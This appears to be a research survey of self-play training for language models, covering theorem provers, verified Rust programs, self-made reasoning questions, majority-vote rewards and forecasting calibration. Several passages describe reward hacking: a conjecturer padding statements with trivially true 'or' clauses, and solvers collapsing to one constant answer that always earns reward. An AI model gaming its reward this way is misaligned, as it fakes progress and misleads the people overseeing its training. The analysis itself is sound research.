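After 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is almost a hundred times larger, solved at pass@4. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all the problems. Researchers often estimate it from a larger number of attempts. If c out of n attempts succeed, then

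pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With two successes in eight attempts, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four contain no success, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

The comparison favours the small model. Its total includes every problem it solved at any point in training, and after about 200 rounds it had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem. The large model might well do better with that many attempts. The small model had also trained on these problems, so the result measures how much of a fixed problem set the prover can solve with this much compute, and is weak evidence of how well it would do on new theorems.

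A comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small model is more informative. Bailey and colleagues tested three versions without a Conjecturer and took the best as their baseline. They fitted S-shaped curves to the share of problems solved as compute grew, to estimate each method's limit. The estimated limit for SGS was 7% higher than the baseline's, and SGS passed the baseline's limit in fewer than 80 rounds. SGS also solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 problems that the baseline never solved, though it had 8 million generations and the baseline had 4 million.

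The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full SGS | Fitted limit of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Fitted limit of 65.5%, with degenerate conjectures late in training |
| Conjecturer not trained | Better than the baseline, worse than SGS without the Guide |
| Conjecturer not shown the unsolved problems, and no Guide | No better than the baseline |
| A different training algorithm, CISPO, for the Solver | Almost the same limit as CISPO without a Conjecturer |

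The untrained Conjecturer works much like the fixed Gemini model in AlphaProof. This Conjecturer helped at first, but the Solver soon mastered the kinds of statement it wrote, leaving few useful exercises. Showing the Conjecturer an unsolved problem seems to have mattered most. Without one, it wrote plenty of statements that the Solver could prove only with difficulty, but practising on them did not help with the problems the researchers cared about.

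By comparison, the Guide made a small difference to the final result. The two limits are 1.6 percentage points apart, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. But SGS was ahead of the version without a Guide throughout training, and the two produced very different conjectures.

### Two ways for the loop to collapse

Without the Guide, the Conjecturer began to produce many more provable problems after about 4 million generations, but the Solver did not improve faster. Over 80% of the conjectures came to have conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length.

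A made-up example shows how such statements get rewarded. "For every whole number n, n² is even, or n is a multiple of 7, or n + 1 is greater than n" is true only because n + 1 is always greater than n. A prover has to find that clause, and it will often fail if there is enough clutter. The statement can then have the intermediate pass rate that the reward favours while containing almost no mathematics. This is reward hacking by the proposer, and even a perfect proof checker doesn't prevent it, because every accepted proof is correct.

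The other collapse starts in the Solver. Training on successful proofs tends to make a model's output less varied. With CISPO, which scores each attempt against the others at the same problem, the Solver soon wrote nearly the same proof every time, so it solved a given statement in all eight attempts or in none. Suppose one Solver always proves half of the conjectures and never proves the rest, while another proves each conjecture in half of its attempts. Both have the same average success, but the first gives the Conjecturer almost no reward to learn from, because a conjecture earns nothing if it is never proved or is among the easiest. The second Solver's results show which conjectures are at the right difficulty. The researchers' own training algorithm kept the Solver's output varied enough for the Conjecturer to keep learning.

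Like KataGo's blind spot, this comes partly from what the system practises. The Conjecturer chooses what the Solver sees, so if its conjectures cover a narrow range, large parts of mathematics can go unpractised. The prover's failures are at least visible, because Lean rejects its bad proofs, whereas KataGo estimated a high chance of winning in positions it was about to lose.

### Programs with proofs

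The same approach works for software if the problem comes with a formal specification, which states what inputs a program may receive and what must be true of its output. Programmers more often rely on unit tests, which run the program on a few chosen inputs. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that should recognise prime numbers but is tested only on the number 3. A program that answers yes to 3 and no to everything else would pass. Formal verification would reject it because it covers every permitted input.

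Their system, PSV, writes programs in Rust and checks them with the verification tool Verus. The proposer sees twelve earlier specifications, each labelled to show how often the solver met it, and writes new ones at a requested difficulty. The solver makes ten attempts at each new specification, and each attempt includes a program and the annotations Verus needs for its proof. The researchers then train the solver on the programs Verus accepts, keeping at most one per specification. They do not penalise rejected programs, because Verus can fail to verify a correct program. They do not train the proposer, which improves only through the examples it sees.

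Wilf and colleagues ran this loop with a 3-billion-parameter model on three sets of programming problems. The table gives pass@1, the success rate with a single attempt. Each time, the loop started from the specifications in the test set but never trained on human solutions.

| Method | Dafny2Verus (274 problems) | MBPP (78) | HumanEval (85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus: prompting with 50 examples, no training | 24.1% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
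| Expert iteration on the original specifications | 34.5% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| PSV | 65.6% | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The nearly tenfold gain on MBPP somewhat overstates PSV's advantage, because expert iteration did worse there than prompting without training. But PSV also did well on problems it had not practised on. Starting from the Dafny2Verus specifications alone, it reached 25.3% on MBPP and 16.2% on HumanEval, compared with 11.0% on each for expert iteration.

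More compute helped in two ways. Raising the number of new specifications in each round from 1,000 to 32,000 increased pass@1 on MBPP from 22.3% to 44.3%. On Dafny2Verus, spreading 1,000 specifications over five rounds instead of one raised the result from 21.0% to 42.3%. But the gains did not always carry over. When the loop started from Dafny2Verus, going from 4,000 to 32,000 specifications per round left the HumanEval result at about 14%.

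Wilf and colleagues also removed the adjudicator and trained on every program the solver wrote, right or wrong. Pass@1 fell from 65.6% to 31.8% on Dafny2Verus, and by more than half on the other two sets. Removing the difficulty labels lowered the average score by only 5.6%, and always showing the proposer the same examples lowered it by 10.6%. Checking the answers therefore mattered far more on these problems than choosing the questions well.

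Verus guarantees only that a program meets its specification, so there can again be a gap between what is stated and what is meant. One of the paper's examples is a program that finds the largest number in a list. The specification requires that no number in the list exceed the output and that the output be in the list. If the author forgot the second condition, Verus would accept a program that always returned the largest number the computer can store.

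### When the set of proved theorems grows exponentially

These experiments ran for at most a few hundred rounds. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) ask what conditions such a loop would need to keep growing. They model all theorems as an infinite network, linking two theorems if every prover of the kind they consider would have similar success on both. The conjecturer starts from a theorem with a known proof and moves to a random neighbour. If the current prover can prove the neighbour, that theorem and its proof go into the next round's training set.

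Chen and Li make five assumptions:

1. The loop starts with some theorems whose proofs are known.
2. Given enough examples from any collection of theorems with known proofs, training produces a prover that succeeds with at least some fixed probability p on all but a small share ε of that collection.
3. A prover's success rates on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2. If it proves one theorem with probability p, it therefore proves each neighbour with probability at least p/2, and a few attempts will usually find a proof.
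4. The conjecturer can find the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The network is well connected. For any finite set of theorems, count the links of each member and add them up. At least a fixed share of this total, 1/κ, must lead out of the set. (This is for a conjecturer that picks each neighbour with equal probability.)

If ε is less than 1/(2κ²), then with high probability the number of theorems that the prover can prove after t rounds is at least

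c × ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t),

where c depends on the starting theorems and on ε. The number in the outer brackets is greater than 1, so this lower bound grows exponentially.

Suppose every theorem has four neighbours and the network is a tree. A connected set of n theorems has 4n links when counted from each member. The n − 1 links inside the set are each counted twice, so 2n + 2 links lead out. That is always more than half of the total, so we can take κ = 2, and ε must be less than 1/8. If the prover fails on 5% of its training theorems, the bound grows by a factor of (0.95/0.875)², or about 1.18, per round. Starting from one theorem, the loop is guaranteed at least 24 theorems after 20 rounds and about 3,400 after 50. If the prover fails on 15%, the factor is below 1 and the bound no longer guarantees growth, although the loop may still grow.

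Now suppose the theorems form a line, such as 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and so on. When the prover has mastered a stretch of this line, only the theorems at its two ends link to new ones. As the stretch grows, the share of links leading out of it shrinks towards zero, so assumption 5 fails. A conjecturer that moves one step at a time can reach at most two new theorems per round, so the number of mastered theorems grows at most linearly.

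### How realistic the assumptions are

The first assumption is easy to satisfy, since libraries of formal proofs exist. The second is much stronger, because it says that the same number of training examples is enough in every round, however broad or difficult the collection has become, and that ε stays fixed. A network of fixed size would presumably run out of capacity eventually, and the developers would have to train larger models to continue.

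The third and fourth assumptions treat the conjecturer as a reliable source of slightly different problems, but real conjecturers are less reliable. At the start of training, the SGS conjecturer produced a conjecture in a usable format only 51.5% of the time, and a usable conjecture may still be far too hard. Nobody has measured how well connected the network of theorems is. Mathematics has specialised fields with few obvious links between them, which would make assumption 5 doubtful, and Chen and Li regard poorly connected clusters as the more interesting case.

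The theorem is about the number of rounds, so the compute they require has to be considered separately. In the worst case, the number of starting samples needed to reach round t grows as (1/(1 − ε))^t. With ε at 5%, that number has grown 13-fold by round 50. In the tree example, the number of theorems grows faster than this, but each one may need a longer proof and more attempts.

Chen and Li mention two further limits of their model. Unlike the conjecturers in STP and SGS, theirs does not adapt to the current prover, which may make the model too pessimistic. It also works from one theorem at a time, so it cannot combine "X implies Y" with "Y implies Z" to conjecture that X implies Z, although mathematicians do this constantly.

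The SGS experiments neither confirm nor refute the theorem. Their curves level off, but they show how many of 3,323 fixed problems the Solver has solved, and some of those problems may be impossible to solve. The theorem is about everything the prover can prove, including statements nobody would want proved.

### Measuring whether the theorems are varied

A prover could satisfy the growth theorem by learning ever more complicated sums. Chen and Li therefore propose measuring how many theorems lie within a few steps of something the prover can already prove, since it could reach these by reducing them to theorems it can prove. A prover that can prove theorems in several fields will usually have more within reach than one that can prove the same number in a single field.

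They turn this into a score for the training set. Pick a theorem from the training set and take τ random steps along the links. Let q(x) be the probability of ending at theorem x, and let π(x) be the share of its time that a very long walk spends there. The diversity of the training set is

1 / Σ q(x)²/π(x),

where the sum runs over all theorems. In a finite network the highest possible value is 1.

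Suppose there are eight theorems in two clusters of four. Each theorem is linked to the other three in its cluster, and links between clusters are rare enough to ignore. Then π is 1/8 for each theorem. If the training set is all four theorems from one cluster, q after one random step is 1/4 for each of those four, so the sum is 2 and the diversity is 0.5. If the training set is instead two theorems from each cluster, one random step can reach all eight. Then q is 1/12 for each of the four theorems in the training set and 1/6 for each of the others, so the sum is about 1.11 and the diversity is 0.9.

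Chen and Li use the score to design a conjecturer that favours neighbours from which the next steps spread out widely, which makes it more likely to leave a cluster. For one special kind of clustered network, they prove a much lower upper bound on the time it takes to explore the whole network than they obtain for random steps. Because both results are upper bounds, they do not prove that the random conjecturer is slower.

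The score addresses the same failure as the Guide in SGS. The Guide rates a conjecture on how it is written, so its instructions have to anticipate each kind of clutter. The diversity score depends instead on which other statements the conjecture leads to, so it would penalize any kind of clutter, provided that the cluttered statements lead mainly to each other. But computing the score requires knowing which theorems are neighbours, and Chen and Li would train another model on pairs of related theorems to determine this. They report no experiments with a real prover, so it is unknown whether a conjecturer could learn to fool that model too.

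### Machine-checked and unchecked mathematics in 2026

AlphaProof earned its silver-medal score with proofs that Lean checked. In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, which human graders marked. By June 2026, Chen and Li could also cite systems that reportedly help with open research problems.

How far to trust such a result depends on who or what checked it. If Lean has accepted the proof, a mathematician needs to confirm only that the formal statement and its definitions match the claim. If the proof is in prose, somebody competent has to follow every step, because a fluent argument can hide a gap. A large number of AI-written proofs is therefore impressive only to the extent that somebody has done the relevant check. Scores on benchmarks of formal problems also need careful interpretation, as the 1,677 discarded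 statements show.

SGS was not meant to be the strongest prover. Its Solver writes each proof in one go, whereas Bailey and colleagues note that the best formal systems of early 2026 used more elaborate strategies, with language models working as agents. They see no reason why self-play could not train those systems too. They also suggest replacing Lean with a trained model that judges proofs in ordinary language, arguing that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they can't check their answers perfectly. Self-play could then cover mathematics that nobody has translated into Lean, but the judge would accept some false proofs, and training would reward the Solver for producing them.

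## Self-made reasoning problems: decided by programs, documents or the model's own vote

Lean can check only what someone has translated into a formal language, which excludes most questions people ask a language model. In 2025, three groups published self-play loops for more ordinary reasoning problems. Each loop rewards the proposer for questions that the solver gets right only some of the time. The loops differ mainly in where the answer key comes from.

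### Three answer keys

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to both propose and solve problems about Python programs. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For example, the program might count the vowels in a word, with the input "banana" and the output 3. The solver might have to predict the output, find an input that produces it (any word with three vowels would do), or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python then checks the solver's answer. This check is almost as hard to fool as Lean, but it covers only the behaviour of programs.

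*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes its answers from documents. One model again plays both roles. The proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question and its answer, and the solver sees only the question. Liu and colleagues argue that self-play without documents stalls partly because the proposer and solver know the same things, so the proposer can't ask anything really new.

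*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside source. It trains two copies of a model separately, one as proposer and one as solver. The proposer writes a mathematics problem, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct.

In all three loops, the solver earns 1 for matching the key. A wrong answer earns 0 in SPICE and R-Zero, while Absolute Zero gives −0.5 for a wrong answer and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that match the key:

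- Absolute Zero: 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1.
- SPICE: exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02), or −0.1 if the question is unusable.
- R-Zero: 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch, with 0 as the minimum.

The table shows what a usable question earns, leaving out R-Zero's penalty.

| Share of attempts matching the key | Absolute Zero | SPICE | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
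| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | Cannot happen |
| 1/8 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for questions that the solver almost never gets right, while R-Zero and SPICE give the highest reward for questions that it gets right in half its attempts. When Liu and colleagues tried all three reward formulas in SPICE, the average benchmark score was 40.7% with Absolute Zero's formula, 43.6% with R-Zero's and 44.9% with their own.

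The formulas for SPICE and R-Zero look alike, but in R-Zero s measures how much the solver's answers agree with each other. The proposer therefore earns the most reward for questions on which those answers are badly split, which are also the questions on which a vote is least reliable.

### What the loops gained

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen's coding model at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and its scores rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. Practice on programs also helped with mathematics. Two 7-billion-parameter models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics tests, whereas expert coding models that other groups had trained with RLVR gained only 0.65 on average. These figures compare scores before and after training, so they don't show how long the gains would continue.

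Liu and colleagues ran all three loops on the same four base models, which makes the loops easier to compare. The table gives the average score on eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0% | 46.3% | 46.5% | 48.7% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7% | 20.3% | 21.7% | 25.2% |
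| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5% | 29.9% | 29.4% | 32.4% |

SPICE scores highest on every model, though its own developers ran the comparison. Oddly, in 20 of the 44 cases, SPICE's score on a test matches that of another method or the untrained model to one decimal place. Some ties are expected on short tests, but several of these scores are averages over 32 runs. The exact size of SPICE's lead is therefore uncertain.

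Part of the gain may also have little to do with reasoning. In Liu and colleagues' SPICE paper, R-Zero training raised Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 72.6% to 90.5%. In Huang and colleagues' R-Zero paper, the score rose from 87.8% to 92.1%. The same loop therefore appears to add 18 points or 4, mostly because the two groups got different scores for the untrained model. Differences in prompts and answer formats could explain much of this, because a base model can often solve a problem but doesn't give its answer in a form the grader accepts.

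The main results for Absolute Zero, SPICE and R-Zero are all accuracy scores, and none of them measures calibration. Right-or-wrong rewards like these give no reason to expect calibration to improve.

### How much the documents help

Liu and colleagues trained SPICE for 640 steps and report steady improvement. To check whether both roles were improving, they tested later versions of each against a fixed version of the other from step 200. The fixed solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the proposer's questions got harder. On the fixed proposer's questions, the solver's success rate rose from 55% to 85% with training.

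Qwen3-4B's average on these tests rose from 35.8% to 43.9% with documents and to 40.7% without them. The loop kept about three fifths of its gain when the proposer could use only its own knowledge.

Documents also guarantee less than a program run does. In an example from the SPICE paper, the proposer reads a passage about the scale of the solar system. Early in training, it asks for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. Later it invents an alien moon that exactly covers its star at a slightly different distance from the planet, and asks how far away the star is. The answer key gives the Sun's distance from Earth, 149.6 million km, which is close enough to the correct figure of about 149.7 million for a multiple-choice question. The passage supplies a true number, but the proposer has to reason correctly for that number to answer the new question. As the questions move further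 from the text, the key depends more on the reasoning of the model being trained.

The documents can also be wrong, like the old textbooks that blamed stomach ulcers on stress, and the solver would then earn rewards for repeating their errors. SPICE can make a model's answers follow the documents more closely, but this makes them more truthful only to the extent that the documents are right.

### R-Zero's labels get worse

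Huang and colleagues followed R-Zero for four rounds on three sizes of Qwen3 model. The table shows average scores on mathematics tests.

| Parameters | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8% | 27.4% | 27.2% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| 4 billion | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |

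Most of the gain came in the first round. The largest model improved for the longest, but its score fell in round 4. All three models were still better than at the start.

To see what was going wrong, the researchers took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared the solver's majority answers with GPT-4o's, which they assumed to be correct. The majority answer matched GPT-4o's on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the solver's exact accuracy is uncertain. But by round 3, the training loop was probably rewarding a wrong answer on more than a third of its questions and giving no reward for the right one.

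The questions had become harder. The solver from the end of round 1 answered 59% of the first set correctly and 47% of the third. As a safeguard, R-Zero keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers agree with the most common one. This removes some very unclear questions, and general reasoning scores fell from 31.2% to 26.7% without it. But the filter also removes questions on which the solver nearly always gives the same answer, where the vote would usually be most trustworthy, and it keeps some questions whose official answer got only three votes out of ten.

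R-Zero can still be useful as preparation for training on human-labelled problems. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.0% after training on those problems alone, 51.3% with two rounds of R-Zero beforehand, and only 49.6% with three.

### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own judgements only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made this idea measurable. Let J(f) be the average accuracy of a model f. A verifier g, which may be the same model, rates f's answers, and a weighting rule favours those with high ratings. Write f_g for f with its answers weighted in this way. The generation-verification gap is

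gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f).

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right. The model rates them all and discards the worse-rated half, and 75% of the remaining answers are right. The gap is 15 percentage points. If the model learns to imitate the remaining answers perfectly, its accuracy rises to 75%, and if it imitates them imperfectly, its accuracy rises by less. If the gap is zero, the ratings can't improve the model.

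Song and colleagues measured the gap by having base models from several families answer each question 128 times and rate every answer. For very small models and the older Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every rating method, even though these models answered a fair number of questions correctly. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with the compute used for the model's original training, but only with some rating methods.

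That is encouraging for self-improvement, but when a model repeatedly trained on its own selected answers, the gap shrank to zero within a few rounds, and larger models were no slower to reach that point. The answers also became less varied. Most models could not improve themselves on tasks that required retrieving information. A model that doesn't know a fact usually has little to check its answer against, so this kind of loop is least likely to help with plain factual questions.

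R-Zero's own gap can be roughly estimated from its figures, with the majority vote as the verifier. The votes in each round came from the solver before that round's training. According to GPT-4o, single answers from these solvers were right 48%, 53% and 45% of the time on the three sets of questions, while the majority was right 79%, 69% and 63% of the time. Voting added 31 percentage points in the first round but only 16 and 18 in the next two.

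### Why voting helps, then stalls

Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 40% of the time. On question A, its wrong answers are scattered, so the right answer is the most common one. On question B, it gives the same wrong answer half the time. With enough attempts, a vote that selects the most common answer will be right on A and wrong on B. If training makes the model always give that answer, its accuracy goes from 40% to 100% on A and from 40% to 0% on B, which raises the average from 40% to 50%.

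After that, the model always gives the same answer to each question, so voting makes no difference. The gap is zero and improvement stops. The model also no longer gives the right answer to B, which it used to find fairly often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

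Real training is more complicated, because what a model learns from one question affects its answers to others. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested majority-vote rewards on human-written mathematics problems, with no proposer. Their experiments therefore isolate the effect of the vote from any problems that increasingly hard questions might cause.

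They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by sampling 32 answers to each problem and rewarding those that matched the most common one. On two of their three training sets, the model's peak accuracy on new competition problems was essentially the same as with reinforcement learning on the true answers. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. This is strong evidence that a model can learn something from its own vote, at least in mathematics, where wrong answers to a problem tend to differ from one another.

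The third training set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 harder problems. For the first 400 to 600 steps, the model improved about as fast as it did when trained with true answers, and it reached 75% of that training's final performance. Its accuracy then collapsed while the reward shot up. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

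Giving the same answer to every problem is the best possible strategy under the reward, because the model always agrees with itself and earns 1 every time without solving anything. Training longer on MATH, one of the two easier sets, also ended in collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping when accuracy peaks, which requires an outside check on a small set of problems with known answers, used only to decide when to stop.

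*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of the same failure in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. The model correctly works out that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. It does the same after correctly deriving the top speed of a wheel. Both answers earn full reward. The model could evidently still solve these problems, so the training had damaged its final answers more than its ability to work them out.

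Collapse also undermines the easiest way to estimate a model's confidence without asking for it, which is to measure how often its answers agree. Agreement normally goes along with accuracy, which is why voting works. After collapse, the model gives the same answer every time to questions that it gets wrong, so its apparent confidence is at its highest but no longer indicates accuracy. Polling several different models at answer time would avoid this failure, but not errors that the models share.

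Declines of this kind are common in majority-vote training but may not be inevitable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines for three other Qwen models trained on MATH, but training stayed stable with a method that also used rephrased versions of the problems. *MM-Zero* (2026), a self-play loop for models that take images as well as text, was still improving after five rounds. That is a short run, but R-Zero's largest model went only three rounds without a decline.

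In October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* still described the question of when training without labels works as unsettled. It cited findings that gains can come from rewards unrelated to correctness, or from test problems that were in the model's earlier training data. A higher benchmark score after majority-vote training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the votes.

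### G-Zero's claim to need no outside check

In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view that a loop can improve a model even where there is no answer key, and their loop uses neither a vote nor a judge. A proposer writes a request and a short hint about how to answer it well. The solver, which they call the generator, answers once without the hint and once with it. Training then makes the model favour the answer it gave with the hint, so that it learns to answer that way without a hint.

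The proposer's reward measures how much the hint changes the solver's view of its own unaided answer. A language model gives a probability to each successive word or piece of a word. The signal, called Hint-δ, is

δ = average of [log(probability without the hint) − log(probability with the hint)],

taken over all the pieces of the unaided answer. If the hint lowers each probability from 0.5 to 0.4, δ is log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. A trivial request or a useless hint should leave the probabilities almost unchanged. The proposer therefore has to find requests on which the solver could do better and hints that make a difference. The researchers subtract penalties for long hints and repetitive requests.

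They train the solver only on the half of the examples with the lower δ, because a hint that changes the answer a lot may give the solution away. In that half, δ averaged between 0.04 and 0.06, depending on the type of request, so the hints lowered the probabilities by only about 5%.

This signal does not distinguish a true hint from a false one. If the request is about the cause of a stomach ulcer and the hint is to concentrate on stress, the solver's answer will shift toward stress, and training will favor that wrong answer. The method relies on the model's hints usually being good, which is plausible for advice such as "compare the costs first" but much less so for facts the model has wrong.

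After two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 33.95% to 35.43% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77% to 43.90% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table groups the results by what the tests measure. IFEval has several scoring rules, and the table uses the strictest.

| Test | What earns a point | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | Matching the known answer | 10.4% → 11.2% | 5.9% → 6.8% |
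| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | Matching the known answer | 7.2% → 12.4% | 0.4% → 0.6% |
| IFEval | Following every instruction in the request | 43.1% → 43.8% | 58.4% → 59.5% |
| AlpacaEval | A model judge preferring the reply to GPT-4-Turbo's | 8.9% → 8.5% | 24.1% → 27.9% |

Only the mathematics tests measure whether answers are correct. The largest gain, on AIME 2025, is evidence for G-Zero, because the answers are known and the loop never used them. But each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about one and a half more problems solved, and Llama hardly improved on the same test. R-Zero did better than G-Zero on both years' problems with the Qwen model, though it lowered both models' average over all seven scores. IFEval checks whether a reply follows instructions, such as those about format, which a false reply can also do. AlpacaEval, where Llama gained most, measures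 preference.

More than 70% of G-Zero's training examples were advice, writing and other open-ended requests, but the evaluations measured neither calibration nor whether the model's advice became more accurate. So we can't tell from these results whether G-Zero made the model's open-ended answers truer, less true or only more pleasing.

The paper also includes a proof that, under simplifying assumptions, some round of the loop will produce a model close to the best achievable. One of its conditions is that the answer with the hint is nearly always better than the answer without it. An answer key could test that condition in mathematics, but whether it holds for open-ended advice is the question at issue. The proof also doesn't identify which round produces the good model, so somebody would still need an independent way to compare the models from different rounds.

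## Forecasting and stated confidence: probabilities scored against outcomes

A question about the future needs no answer key, because events will supply the answer. One question on Polymarket, an online betting market, was whether Sam Altman would attend the 2025 US presidential inauguration. Nobody could look up the answer beforehand, but anyone could check it afterwards, and the wording of a forecast could not change it. The answer also didn't depend on any model's output, unlike R-Zero's majority vote, which repeated the errors of the model it was grading.

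Forecasting also makes calibration part of the task. On a yes-or-no question, the model gives only a probability, and a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score rewards it for reporting its actual estimate. It cannot score well by giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence, as the model trained on mathematics problems with the Brier score alone did.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecast gives it 70% while another gives it 90%. If the event happens, their Brier losses are 0.09 and 0.01. If it doesn't, they are 0.49 and 0.81. The overconfident forecast scores better seven times in ten, but its average loss is higher, at 0.25 compared with 0.21, because it does much worse the other three times. A training method therefore has to take the size of the losses into account, because one that only counts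 which forecast came closer will reward overconfidence.

### Ranking pairs of forecasts

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, collected 12,100 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. They used 9,800 for training and 2,300 for testing, and trained two models with 14 billion parameters each. The method has four steps:

1. The model reads a question and a summary of news from before the question resolved, reasons about it, and gives a probability.
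2. It tries again, up to four times, until it gives a different probability. If it never does, the researchers drop the question.
3. The researchers rank the two forecasts by their distance from the outcome. If the event did not happen, a forecast of 4% ranks above one of 8%.
4. They train the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-ranked response more likely relative to the lower-ranked one.

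This produced pairs of forecasts for 9,427 questions. As a control, the researchers also trained each model on the same pairs in random order. All the test questions resolved at least ten days after the last training question. The table gives the average Brier scores on the test questions. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

| Model | Before training | Random ranking | Ranking by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
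| Phi-4 14B | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.196. The control with random rankings is important because the training material contained news that the models might have learned from. Random rankings helped much less, so most of the gain must have come from the outcomes.

However, DPO uses only which forecast came closer, so it has the weakness described above. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 90% will come closer to the outcome than a forecast of 70% seven times in ten, and DPO would reward it each time. The results are consistent with some drift towards extreme forecasts. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the share of forecasts within about 22 percentage points of the outcome rose from 23.2% to 32.8%, while the share that missed by more than about 70 points rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Both shares also rose for Phi-4. Better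 forecasting would also put more forecasts close to the outcome, and the Brier scores did improve, but Turtel and colleagues did not measure calibration separately.

### Rewarding the Brier score directly

In a second paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier loss itself as a penalty. They found that even this proper reward could produce extreme overconfidence because of how a common training algorithm processes it.

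The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains only the two forecasts above, 70% and 90%. The 90% forecast's reward is 0.04 above the group average if the event happens and 0.16 below if it doesn't. Its expected reward is therefore 0.02 below the group average (0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16), so without the division training would correctly favour the 70% forecast. But dividing by the standard deviation turns both gaps into 1. The 90% forecast then scores +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4, so training favours it.

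With the division, 39.3% of the trained model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. It gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, although in its reasoning it had called the chance "extremely low, almost zero". Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model began mixing Chinese with English and writing gibberish. The researchers reduced both problems by adding penalties for unreadable or unexplained answers.

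Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, worked out what the division does in general. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k given the evidence the model has read, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's forecasts would earn if k happened. For large groups, training behaves as if the probability of k were proportional to

q(k) / σ(k).

Suppose the true probability is 70% and all the forecasts are close to 70%. A small change in the forecast then affects the reward 7/3 times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Training therefore pushes the forecasts towards odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%, instead of 7 to 3. When the forecasts reach 84%, the same calculation gives a target of about 93%, and the target keeps moving towards certainty. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities.

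Ye and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the division worsens probability scores, mostly by damaging calibration. The outcome the model rated most likely was correct about as often with the division as without it, so developers who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The next table gives Turtel and colleagues' results on 1,265 Polymarket questions. To measure calibration error, they sorted the forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and averaged the gaps between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

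| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
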